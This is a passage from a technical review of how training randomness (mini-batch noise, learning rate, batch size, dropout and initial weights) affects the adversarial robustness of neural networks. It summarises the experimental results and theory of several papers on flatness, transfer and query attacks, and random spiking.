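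Their argument for why SGD finds flat minima rests on stability. In a direction with curvature $a$, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away. Mini-batch noise makes it harder still to stay near a sharp minimum. Ma and Ying call a minimum stable to order $k$ if the $k$-th moments of the weights' displacement from it stay bounded. For such a minimum, they prove that every weight $\theta_j$ satisfies

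$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^{2k} \le \frac{2^k B^{k-1}}{\eta^k}.$$

For $k = 1$ the right-hand side is $2/\eta$, which doesn't depend on the batch size. This limit also applies to gradient descent without noise, so in this theory a high learning rate favours flatness even without noise. The batch size first appears at $k = 2$, where the limit is $4B/\eta^2$. In the theory, small batches therefore also restrict how far the gradients of a few training examples can exceed the rest.

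Ma and Ying also measured both gradients in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The two gradients were strongly correlated across runs, and both tended to be smaller with high learning rates and small batches. This supports the proposed link, but a small average gradient on training images does not guarantee high robust accuracy.

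### Where the link breaks down

The inequality applies to one input at a time, and the result about flat minima covers only the training inputs. Ma and Ying extend that result to nearby inputs by assuming that the output's gradient doesn't grow too much when the weights move slightly. The extended bound is very loose. At $k = 1$, for a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 images at a learning rate of 0.1, it contains a factor of about 4.7 million. A higher $k$ reduces this factor but requires a stronger form of stability.

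The bound also depends on the size of the first layer's weights, so it is affected by the same rescaling that undermines measures of flatness. If rescaling makes the first layer ten times larger, the gradient with respect to $W$ shrinks by a factor of ten and the network looks flatter in those weights, but the input gradient stays the same. Ma and Ying argue that SGD tends to keep the layers balanced. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, $\|W\|$ rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had nearly levelled off by the end.

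In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) applied similar reasoning to all layers and to the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They showed that a higher learning rate should lower this curvature if the loss is smooth and training is stable and close to convergence. They also assumed that a sum of ratios over the layers, whose first term compares the sizes of $x$ and $W$, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They studied attributions, which are maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Lower curvature makes these maps harder to manipulate, but an attacker may still be able to change the prediction itself.

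High confidence can also make a vulnerable network look smooth. Suppose a network with two classes gives the right class a score 10 higher than the wrong one. Its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is $\log(1 + e^{-10})$, or about 0.000045. The gradient of the loss is also about 0.000045 times the size of the gradient of the score difference. Suppose an attacker can steadily lower the difference by 12 within the perturbation budget. Extrapolating from the gradient at the clean image gives a rise in loss of only 0.0005, but the difference actually falls to $-2$, the loss rises to 2.1, and the network gives the wrong answer.

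Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out this connection between confidence and flatness. Let $w$ be the weights of the last layer, $\phi$ the signals entering it, and $p_j$ the probability that the network assigns to class $j$. For a single input, their measure of sharpness is

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1 - p_j).$$

With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. The sum is the same whether the favoured class is right or wrong.

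They proved that low sharpness limits how much the loss can rise near an input, but the guaranteed radius stops growing as sharpness approaches zero. They then multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by factors of up to 50. This makes the network more confident without changing which class gets the highest score, so it can't remove any adversarial inputs. The loss became flatter close to each image but rose steeply farther away.

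Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness as a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 altered images. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the loss continued to rise. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence. Flatness can therefore give some protection close to a clean image, but it doesn't show that the network's answer is correct.

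### Learning rate and batch size under attack

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) tested how training settings affect robustness to two kinds of attack. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD for up to 200 epochs, and held back 20% of the training images to decide when to stop. Their default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum carries part of each update over to the next, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. They changed one setting at a time and averaged the results over three runs.

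The attacks used 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures, all trained with default settings, and searched for alterations in flat regions where the surrogates' loss was high. The query attack, Square Attack, changed random square patches of the image and could query the target up to 500 times.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
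|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate made the networks much more resistant to the transfer attack but less resistant to the query attack. Raising the batch size also helped against the transfer attack, but only at the largest sizes.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
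|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| 128 | 95% | 0% | 34% |
| 512 | 94% | 2% | 33% |
| 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

The results for queries show no clear effect of batch size. The default settings gave 26% in the learning-rate series and 34% in the batch-size series, so results can differ by eight points with no change in settings. The drop from 26% to 13% at the lowest learning rate is harder to explain by chance.

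On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but lowered it against query-based attacks from 34% to 12%. Clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, a large loss compared with the nine-point gain against transfer attacks.

The two attacks respond in opposite directions because they use different gradients. A query attack explores the target's loss surface. If that surface is smooth, the attacker generally needs a larger change to reach a wrong answer, so fewer images can be misclassified within the budget. A transfer attack follows the surrogates' gradients and works best when the target's gradients point the same way. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at different rates. They measured the cosine similarity between the models' input gradients, which is 1 when the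 gradients point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. The median was about 0.25 for high-rate targets and close to zero for low-rate ones.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They use an upper limit on the probability of transfer. This limit falls as the gradients become less similar, but rises as the target becomes less smooth. A rougher target therefore lowers the limit only if the drop in gradient similarity outweighs the direct effect of roughness.

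The protection may also depend on the attacker's choice of surrogates. All ten surrogates used the default learning rate, so a target trained at 0.0001 differed from them in learning rate as well as seed. An attacker who knew the target's learning rate could train surrogates at the same rate, and the attack might then transfer much better.

Zimmer and Karame did not run a white-box attack on the targets. Among the single networks in these series, the highest robust accuracy under query attacks was 36%. This is an upper limit on that network's white-box robust accuracy, since an attacker with the weights can run the same query attack and many stronger ones. Ordinary networks usually score under 10% on AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack.

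They also tried 100 combinations of settings to find networks that resist both attacks. The best single network kept 87% clean accuracy, with 51% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks. It used a learning rate of 0.13, a batch size of 1,024 and much weaker weight decay than the default. Resistance to transfer therefore doesn't require a low learning rate. Adversarial training did far better, with about 69% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 68% against query attacks, at almost the same clean accuracy.

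### How much of this is due to noise?

These experiments don't isolate mini-batch noise, because the learning rate and batch size also affect how far training gets and which minima are stable. Over 200 epochs, a batch size of 128 gives about 62,500 updates and a batch size of 2,048 about 3,900. For the same number of updates and gradients of the same size, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the total length of the steps about 1,000 times shorter. The network at the lowest learning rate lost 12 points of clean accuracy, so it may have resisted transferred attacks partly because it was less fully trained.

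The noise scale $\eta/B$ doesn't explain the results well either. A learning rate of 0.1 with a batch size of 2,048 gives the same ratio as a learning rate of 0.00625 with a batch size of 128. Over equal numbers of epochs, the total of learning rate times updates is also the same, though early stopping may have ended the runs at different points. Yet robust accuracy under transfer was 27% with the large batch. With the small batch, it was 5% at a learning rate of 0.004 and 1% at 0.008, which lie on either side of 0.00625.

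Changing the weight decay had a similarly large effect, even though it doesn't change $\eta/B$. Reducing it from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised robust accuracy under transfer from 0% to 41%, but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 87%. The 41% figure is unreliable, since half and twice the 0.000004 weight decay gave 27% and 18%. But all three results are well above zero, so a network can become much harder to attack by transfer without a change in learning rate or batch size.

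A more direct test would be to train networks with different amounts of noise, keeping the learning rate, batch size and number of updates fixed, and then attack them. Mori and Ueda's method of combining two batches makes this possible, because it adds noise without changing those settings. Adversarial inputs exist with or without the noise. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, fooled networks trained with L-BFGS, which normally uses the whole training set at each step.

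Comparisons between optimisers provide the missing white-box evidence, although they too change more than the noise. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD with Adam and RMSProp, another method that scales the step for each weight separately. They tried many learning rates for each optimiser and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three runs:

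| Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.2% | 53.9% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| Adam | 90.7% | 50.6% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| RMSProp | 90.5% | 47.9% | 14.0% | 0.3% |

The network trained with SGD resisted very small changes better than the other two, but at half the usual budget of 8/255 all three had almost no protection. The pattern was similar on most of the other six image datasets. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained with SGD classified 31.5% of attacked digits correctly, compared with 8.8% for Adam and 7.3% for RMSProp.

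Ma and colleagues attributed the gap to a mechanism other than noise. They studied linear models and replaced the adaptive methods with sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. Some patterns in natural images, mostly fine detail, are so faint that a model can classify well without them. The simplified analysis assumes the training data lacks these patterns, so training doesn't correct the weights that respond to them. An attacker can exploit those weights by adding the patterns to an input.

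Suppose a model has three inputs and the pattern $(1, -2, 1)$ never occurs in its training data. A gradient such as $(3, 1, -1)$ is orthogonal to the pattern, because $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$, so ordinary gradient descent leaves the model's response to the pattern unchanged. Sign gradient descent uses only the gradient's signs, $(1, 1, -1)$, and changes the response because $1 - 2 - 1 = -2$. In a three-input experiment of this kind, sign gradient descent ended with an adversarial loss about 15% higher than gradient descent, although both fitted the clean data almost perfectly.

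For deep networks, Ma and colleagues multiplied together upper limits on how much each layer can amplify a change. On CIFAR-10 the product was 26.8 for SGD, 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp. This order is roughly what the theory predicts, but the small difference between SGD and Adam seems unlikely to explain the gap at 2/255 by itself. Such products are also loose upper limits on the whole network's sensitivity.

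### Flat networks as a source of attacks

A flat network can also help the attacker by serving as a surrogate. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided its learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. At every epoch, they used it to build adversarial inputs and tested them on other trained networks. For each of nine targets, the attack worked best with inputs built between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first reduction.

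The surrogate's sharpness dropped abruptly at the same time. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose again and the attacks transferred less well. To test whether flatness itself mattered, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights with the gradient from that point. Attacks from these surrogates transferred better than attacks from surrogates trained with ordinary SGD. A version designed to find unusually large flat regions raised the transfer success rate by up to 47 points compared with stopping SGD early.

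Gubri and colleagues suggest that continued training with SGD leads the weights into narrow holes in the loss, where the network's internal representation is too specific to it. An attack on a flatter surrogate relies more on features that other networks share. This agrees with Zimmer and Karame's finding that smooth targets are more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

Sharpness fell immediately after the learning rate, and with it $\eta/B$, was cut to a tenth. Less noise can thus bring a flatter solution, at least for a while, which complicates the usual view that more noise leads to flatter solutions. Gubri and colleagues' measurements suggest that the weights had been bouncing between the walls of a valley and could now move down towards its floor.

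### Step size during adversarial training

Flatness seems to be a better guide to robustness when researchers measure it on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the loss on attacked images rose when they changed the weights of adversarially trained networks. Networks with a flatter loss, meaning a smaller rise, tended to be more robust on new images. Flatness declined as the networks began to overfit to the attacked training images, so stopping training early gave flatter solutions. These are correlations among adversarially trained networks, so they don't show that flatness alone could replace adversarial training.

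The step size can influence this flatness even without mini-batch noise. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, used gradient descent on the full training set. In ordinary training with this method, the largest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$, the limit of stability, and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose at first but then oscillated downwards to well below $2/\eta$. This happened with several architectures, datasets and ways of generating attacks.

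They also proved that, for a linear classifier on data that it can separate even under attack, every constant step size eventually leads to the same most robust direction, so a larger step size changes the course of training but doesn't make the final classifier more robust. Training can also be erratic. For any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps, and the loss goes up again infinitely often.

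In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analysed SGD with a fresh example at each step. For adversarial least-squares regression on Gaussian data, no constant learning rate guarantees that SGD moves steadily closer to the most robust solution, although such a rate exists for ordinary least squares without label noise. Sabelli showed that the adversarial version behaves much like ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty on large weights. That penalty comes from the attacks in the training objective, and it directly reduces the weights that an attacker could exploit.

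## Dropout during training

Of the three sources of randomness, dropout is the most plausible way to make a single network behave like an average of many. It trains a different subnetwork on each example, and the finished network approximates an average of them all. With mini-batch noise alone, training produces one sample from a distribution of possible weights.

### The algorithm

Take a layer whose units output the values $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The developer chooses a keep probability $p$, often 0.5 in early image networks and 0.9 in language models. For each training example, the software then does the following:

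1. It draws a mask of independent random values $m_1, \dots, m_n$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
2. It replaces each $h_j$ with $m_j h_j$ and computes the rest of the network and the loss.
3. It computes the gradient through the same masked network. A dropped unit contributes nothing to the output, so the weights leading into and out of it get no gradient from this example.
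4. It averages the gradients over the batch and updates the weights.

For prediction, the original method keeps every unit and multiplies the weights leaving the layer by $p$. Without this scaling, the next layer would receive more input than it did in training, twice as much on average if $p = 0.5$.

Most current software scales during training instead, and then uses the weights unchanged for prediction. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, describe this version. In terms of the keep probability, it passes on

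$$\tilde h_j = \frac{m_j h_j}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde h_j] = h_j.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a unit that outputs 3 passes on 3.33 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 3.

### One network as an average of subnetworks

Each of the $n$ units is either present or absent, so there are $2^n$ possible masks. Each mask defines a smaller network, and all of these subnetworks share one set of weights. A layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ subnetworks, but a million updates on batches of 128 use at most 128 million masks. Nearly all the subnetworks are therefore never trained directly, and they work only because their weights were trained as part of other subnetworks.

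A logistic unit shows what weight scaling does with these subnetworks. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$, called the logit, and outputs the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let both inputs be 1, the weights 2 and −1, and the keep probability 1/2. Dropout then acts on the inputs, and the four masks are equally likely:

| Inputs kept | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
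| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is 0.595. Weight scaling halves the weights to 1 and −0.5, which gives a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622.

The 0.622 is exactly the normalised geometric mean of the four predictions. This is the geometric mean of the four probabilities for "yes" (0.542), divided by the sum of that mean and the corresponding mean for "no" (0.329). The scaled weights give the same result because the odds of "yes" are $e^z$, so the geometric mean of the odds is $e$ raised to the average logit. That average is $(0 + 2 - 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$, which is also the logit from the scaled weights.

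The match is exact because the logit is linear in the mask. In a deep network, nonlinear units come between the mask and the output. If the same weighted sum feeds a hidden unit that outputs zero for negative values and passes positive values through, the four masks give outputs of 0, 2, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Weight scaling gives an output of 0.5. Later layers may enlarge or cancel such errors, so weight scaling is only an approximation in a deep network. Leaving dropout on and averaging many predictions avoids this approximation, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian averaging.

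Each member of a deep ensemble starts from its own initial weights and trains separately until it fits the data well, whereas dropout's subnetworks all come from one starting point and one training run. With a keep probability of 1/2, two random subnetworks share about half of their units, with the same incoming weights. If a unit in the first layer responds too strongly to a faint pattern, every subnetwork that contains the unit has the same weakness, and averaging does not remove it. The finished network is also one fixed function with one gradient, so a white-box attacker doesn't face $2^n$ separate networks.

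### Dropout as a penalty on weights

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) analyses dropout in generalised linear models as a penalty on large weights. The strength of the penalty depends on the data.

For linear regression the result is exact. Let $x_{ij}$ be feature $j$ of training example $i$, and apply dropout to the features, with division by $p$. The prediction from the masked features still has mean $x_i \cdot w$. Each factor $m_{ij}/p$ has variance $(1-p)/p$, so the masks add variance to the prediction and raise the expected squared error:

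$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{p} x_{ij} w_j\Big)^2 = \sum_i (y_i - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

The last term is a squared-weight penalty, as in weight decay, but its strength varies from weight to weight. It is stronger for the weight of a feature with large values in many examples than for that of a feature usually close to zero. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 when $p = 0.9$. A developer could minimise the right-hand side directly, with no masks, and get the same weights, just as the implicit gradient penalty of small batches can be applied without randomness.

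In logistic regression, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,x_{ij}^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to one of the two classes on example $i$. As in Walter and colleagues' measure of sharpness, this factor is close to zero when the model is confident, so confident predictions almost switch the penalty off.

Dropout might affect robustness through the penalty. Suppose 100 features all carry the same signal, and a linear model needs weights that add up to 1. It could put the whole weight on one feature, or 0.01 on each. The sum of squared weights is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so dropout favours spreading the weight. The masks should have the same effect, since a model that relies on one feature fails whenever dropout removes it.

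Whether spreading the weight helps depends on how the budget limits the attacker's change. If the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change's Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length, the attacker can shift the output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If it limits the change to each feature ($\ell_\infty$), the maximum shift is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes.

| Weights | $\ell_2$ norm | Largest shift, $\ell_2$ budget | $\ell_1$ norm | Largest shift, $\ell_\infty$ budget |
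|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one feature | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |
| 0.01 on each of 100 | 0.1 | $0.1\varepsilon$ | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |

Spreading the weight makes the model ten times less sensitive to an $\ell_2$ attack but gives no protection against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which can change all 100 features at once.

This example covers only a linear model, and even there dropout may be unnecessary. If the features are identical and all the weights start at zero, the weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary gradient descent spreads the weight evenly across the features without dropout. Plain weight decay favours the same solution.

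Resisting $\ell_\infty$ attacks requires a small $\ell_1$ norm. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training provides pressure in this direction. For logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, training on FGSM inputs minimises the average of

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\big),$$

where $b$ is a constant term. They also tried penalising the $\ell_1$ norm directly in the first layer of a deep maxout network. A coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the $\varepsilon$ that worked for adversarial training, was already too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve generalisation.

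### Accuracy on new data

Dropout first proved useful for large networks trained on labelled datasets small enough to memorise easily. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. The best comparable network without dropout made 160 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Dropping half the hidden units and limiting the weights entering each unit reduced this to about 130. Dropping 20% of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

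The benefit depends on the dataset and the network. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, trained 16 networks for each method and dataset. On MNIST, the average test error was 0.77% without dropout and 0.67% with it. On CIFAR-10, where they used a wide residual network, the error was 4.38% without dropout and 4.46% with it, a difference well within the spread between runs. They tested the dropout networks by averaging ten predictions with dropout left on, which usually lowers the error slightly, so the dropout figures probably overstate how well the method works.

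Large language models have mostly been trained without dropout, because a single pass through the text leaves little overfitting to prevent. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout in the first epoch and raising the rate as training repeats the data.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested dropout in BERT, which fills in hidden words, and in two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. After a single pass through the data, the models trained without dropout did better at language modelling, grammatical judgements, question answering and inference between sentences. "Early dropout", used only at the start of training, also did worse than no dropout.

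Dropout can still help when a model sees the same text many times, which is becoming more common as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. Without dropout, its loss on held-out text began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs. They then tried several remedies and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks:

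| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Random masking of input tokens | 47.98% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.30% |

Most feed-forward layers sit between attention layers, in which a model combines information from different positions in the text. Dropout in the attention layers also stopped the held-out loss from rising, but did little for benchmark accuracy. In the feed-forward layers, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both worked well, while 0.5 was too high. The standard model's benchmark scores began to fall after about 30,000 of the 43,000 steps, so comparing the models at the end of training overstates the benefit of dropout. Stopping the standard model earlier would probably have narrowed the gap.

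Light dropout isn't always enough to prevent overfitting. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million distinct tokens, with a dropout rate of 0.1. With the common weight decay of 0.1, the best held-out loss for a model with 257 million weights was 3.88. Raising weight decay to 1.6 and retuning the learning rate and the number of epochs lowered it to 3.42. The experiment doesn't measure dropout's contribution, since the rate was the same in both cases, but dropout clearly left a lot of overfitting for other methods to remove.

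Other forms of noise may also reduce overfitting to repeated data. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list tuned dropout among the known remedies, but they tested changes to the training text. Their standard model, with 150 million weights and 75 million training tokens, reached its lowest held-out loss, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then got steadily worse. Masking 15% of the input tokens lowered the minimum to 3.910, and replacing 15% with random tokens lowered it to 3.841. The experiments measured loss and ordinary task performance, so they do not show whether dropout makes a model harder to attack.

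### Dropout-trained networks under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that dropout, like pretraining and model averaging, does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial inputs. They used dropout to train their maxout network for MNIST, which misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.2% of such inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

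These figures are a weak test of dropout's effect because there are none for a matching network trained without it. The MNIST network was clearly very vulnerable even with dropout, but dropout might have reduced that vulnerability a little or increased it.

Ge and colleagues made the missing comparison. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network give a particular wrong label, and measured the $\ell_2$ length of that change. A longer average change means a more robust network. They also tested a method of their own, random spiking, and combined both methods with adversarial training:

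| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Dropout | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Random spiking | 2.06 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Random spiking and dropout | 1.79 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Dropout and adversarial training | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Random spiking and adversarial training | 2.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Dropout alone made no consistent difference. With it, the attacker needed a 15% smaller change on MNIST, a slightly larger one on Fashion-MNIST and one of the same size on CIFAR-10. This fits poorly with the penalty account, because the attack used the $\ell_2$ norm, where the linear example suggests that dropout should help most. However, that example applies dropout to the inputs of a linear model, while these networks are deep and apply it to hidden units.

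Dropout might instead give each network different weaknesses, which would hinder transfer attacks. Ge and colleagues suggest that networks trained with dropout are probably less alike than networks trained without it. If so, fooling several of them with a single altered image should require a larger change. On CIFAR-10, fooling eight networks at once required an average change of 0.25 without dropout and 0.26 with it, so dropout seems to have added very little variety there. In their transfer tests, standard and dropout-trained networks were generally the most vulnerable of the nine kinds of network they compared.

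### Random spiking

Random spiking replaces the outputs of randomly chosen units with random values instead of zeros. Ge and colleagues applied it once, after the first convolutional layer, because accuracy fell when they placed it later in the network. They drew the values uniformly between the smallest and largest outputs of that layer in the current batch. Because the noise grows with the outputs, a network can't make it negligible by increasing them all. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen networks increase the outputs of their hidden units, which made fixed-size adversarial changes to those units negligible.

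Ge and colleagues claim that spiking gives additional protection, and their measurements on two datasets support this. With spiking, the average change needed for a successful attack rose from 0.12 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST and nearly doubled on CIFAR-10. Spiking didn't help on MNIST, and it raised the clean error on CIFAR-10 from 4.38% to 5.59%.

The protection on CIFAR-10 is small in absolute terms. Against spiking, the attack needed an average change of length 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to moving each of the image's 3,072 values by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 0.8 levels for the standard network. The usual budget of 8/255 per value allows changes up to 1.74 long, more than five times the average needed against spiking. A stronger attack might find shorter changes.

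Spiking did more to protect the networks from random noise. When Ge and colleagues added Gaussian noise of length 2.5 to CIFAR-10 images, the networks with spiking alone kept their original prediction 83% of the time, compared with 70% or less for methods without spiking. But a deliberate change about an eighth as long was enough, on average, to produce the attacker's chosen label.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training. Ge and colleagues describe using spiking during both training and prediction, and their accuracy figures for it average ten noisy predictions. If they also left spiking on during the attacks, their results combine the effects of randomness in training and randomness at prediction, and the latter can make an attacker's gradients less reliable. Attacking the trained network with spiking switched off would isolate the effect of training.

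Ge and colleagues used a stronger attacker than usual in the transfer tests. They built each adversarial input to fool eight surrogate networks at once, and kept it only if it also fooled at least five of seven other networks. Spiking still did well on all three datasets, and did best when combined with adversarial training. The surrogates included networks trained with the same defence as the target, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker being unaware of spiking.

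### Dropout and adversarial training together

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on clean data even in a network that already uses dropout. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding it to a maxout network trained with dropout lowered the error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%, compared with an average of 0.78% when adversarial training was used.

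The evidence on robustness is less consistent. Ge and colleagues found that adding adversarial training to dropout raised the average change an attacker needed to cause a misclassification from 1.80 to 2.44 on MNIST and from 0.14 to 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.17 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10. They generated the training attacks by running the Carlini–Wagner method against a target model. Training on new attacks against the current network at every step might have helped more on CIFAR-10.

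Neither group compared adversarial training with and without dropout, so dropout's own contribution is unknown. Replacing dropout with spiking raised the required change further, to 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it slightly on MNIST, to 2.36.

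## Random initial weights

Mini-batch noise and dropout add randomness throughout training, whereas the initial weights add it only at the start. The designer chooses the scale of these weights, meaning their typical size, and the seed determines the particular values drawn at that scale. The two are easily confused because a comparison of "initialisations" may vary the scale, which can alter how a network learns, or the seed, which gives another start of the same kind.

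### Scale and lazy training

Random weights stop the units in a layer from staying identical, and a suitable scale keeps the signals in a workable range. Suppose a unit's input $x$ has $d$ entries of typical size 1, and its weights have mean zero and variance $s^2$. Its weighted sum has variance $s^2\|x\|^2 = s^2 d$, so setting $s^2 = 1/d$ gives the sum a typical size of 1 too. If the weights were twice as large, each layer would double the signal, and after ten layers it would be about a thousand times too large.

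*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) describes a variance of $1/d$ as fairly standard in both theory and practice. Many designers use $2/d$ with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Zeroing the negative inputs halves the average squared signal, and doubling the variance makes up for it.

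The scale also affects how far the weights have to move during training. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights that start at the same value, and training must raise that output by 1. If both weights start at 10, each has to rise by only 0.05, or 0.5%, but if both start at 0.1, each has to rise by 0.90, or nine times its initial value.

In lazy training, the regime in which the weights barely move, a linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the whole process:

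$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient on the right is fixed at its random initial value, so training only adjusts how a set of random features are combined. The untrained network's output, $f_{\theta_0}(x)$, also stays in the sum unless training cancels it. In feature learning, the gradient changes during training, and the initial weights may have little effect on the trained network. Width matters as well as scale, since very wide networks can also train lazily.

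### Adversarial inputs before any training

Even an untrained network has adversarial inputs, in the sense that a tiny change to the input can flip the sign of its output. A linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows why. The shortest path from $x$ to the decision boundary runs along $w$ and has length $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$. When the input dimension $d$ is large, a random $w$ is almost perpendicular to $x$, so $|w \cdot x|$ is typically about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ and the boundary is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ away. This distance is 1.8% of the image's norm for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a typical ImageNet photograph.

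Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that the same scaling holds for a network with $k$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j \cdot x)$$

The entries of each $w_j$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$, each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and $\psi$ is a smooth activation function. For any fixed input of length $\sqrt{d}$, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least $1-\gamma$, provided $k$ and $d$ are large enough and $k$ is not exponentially large in $d$. The step has length at most $C\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$, where $C$ depends only on $\psi$. This bound doesn't grow with $d$, so the change shrinks relative to the input as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

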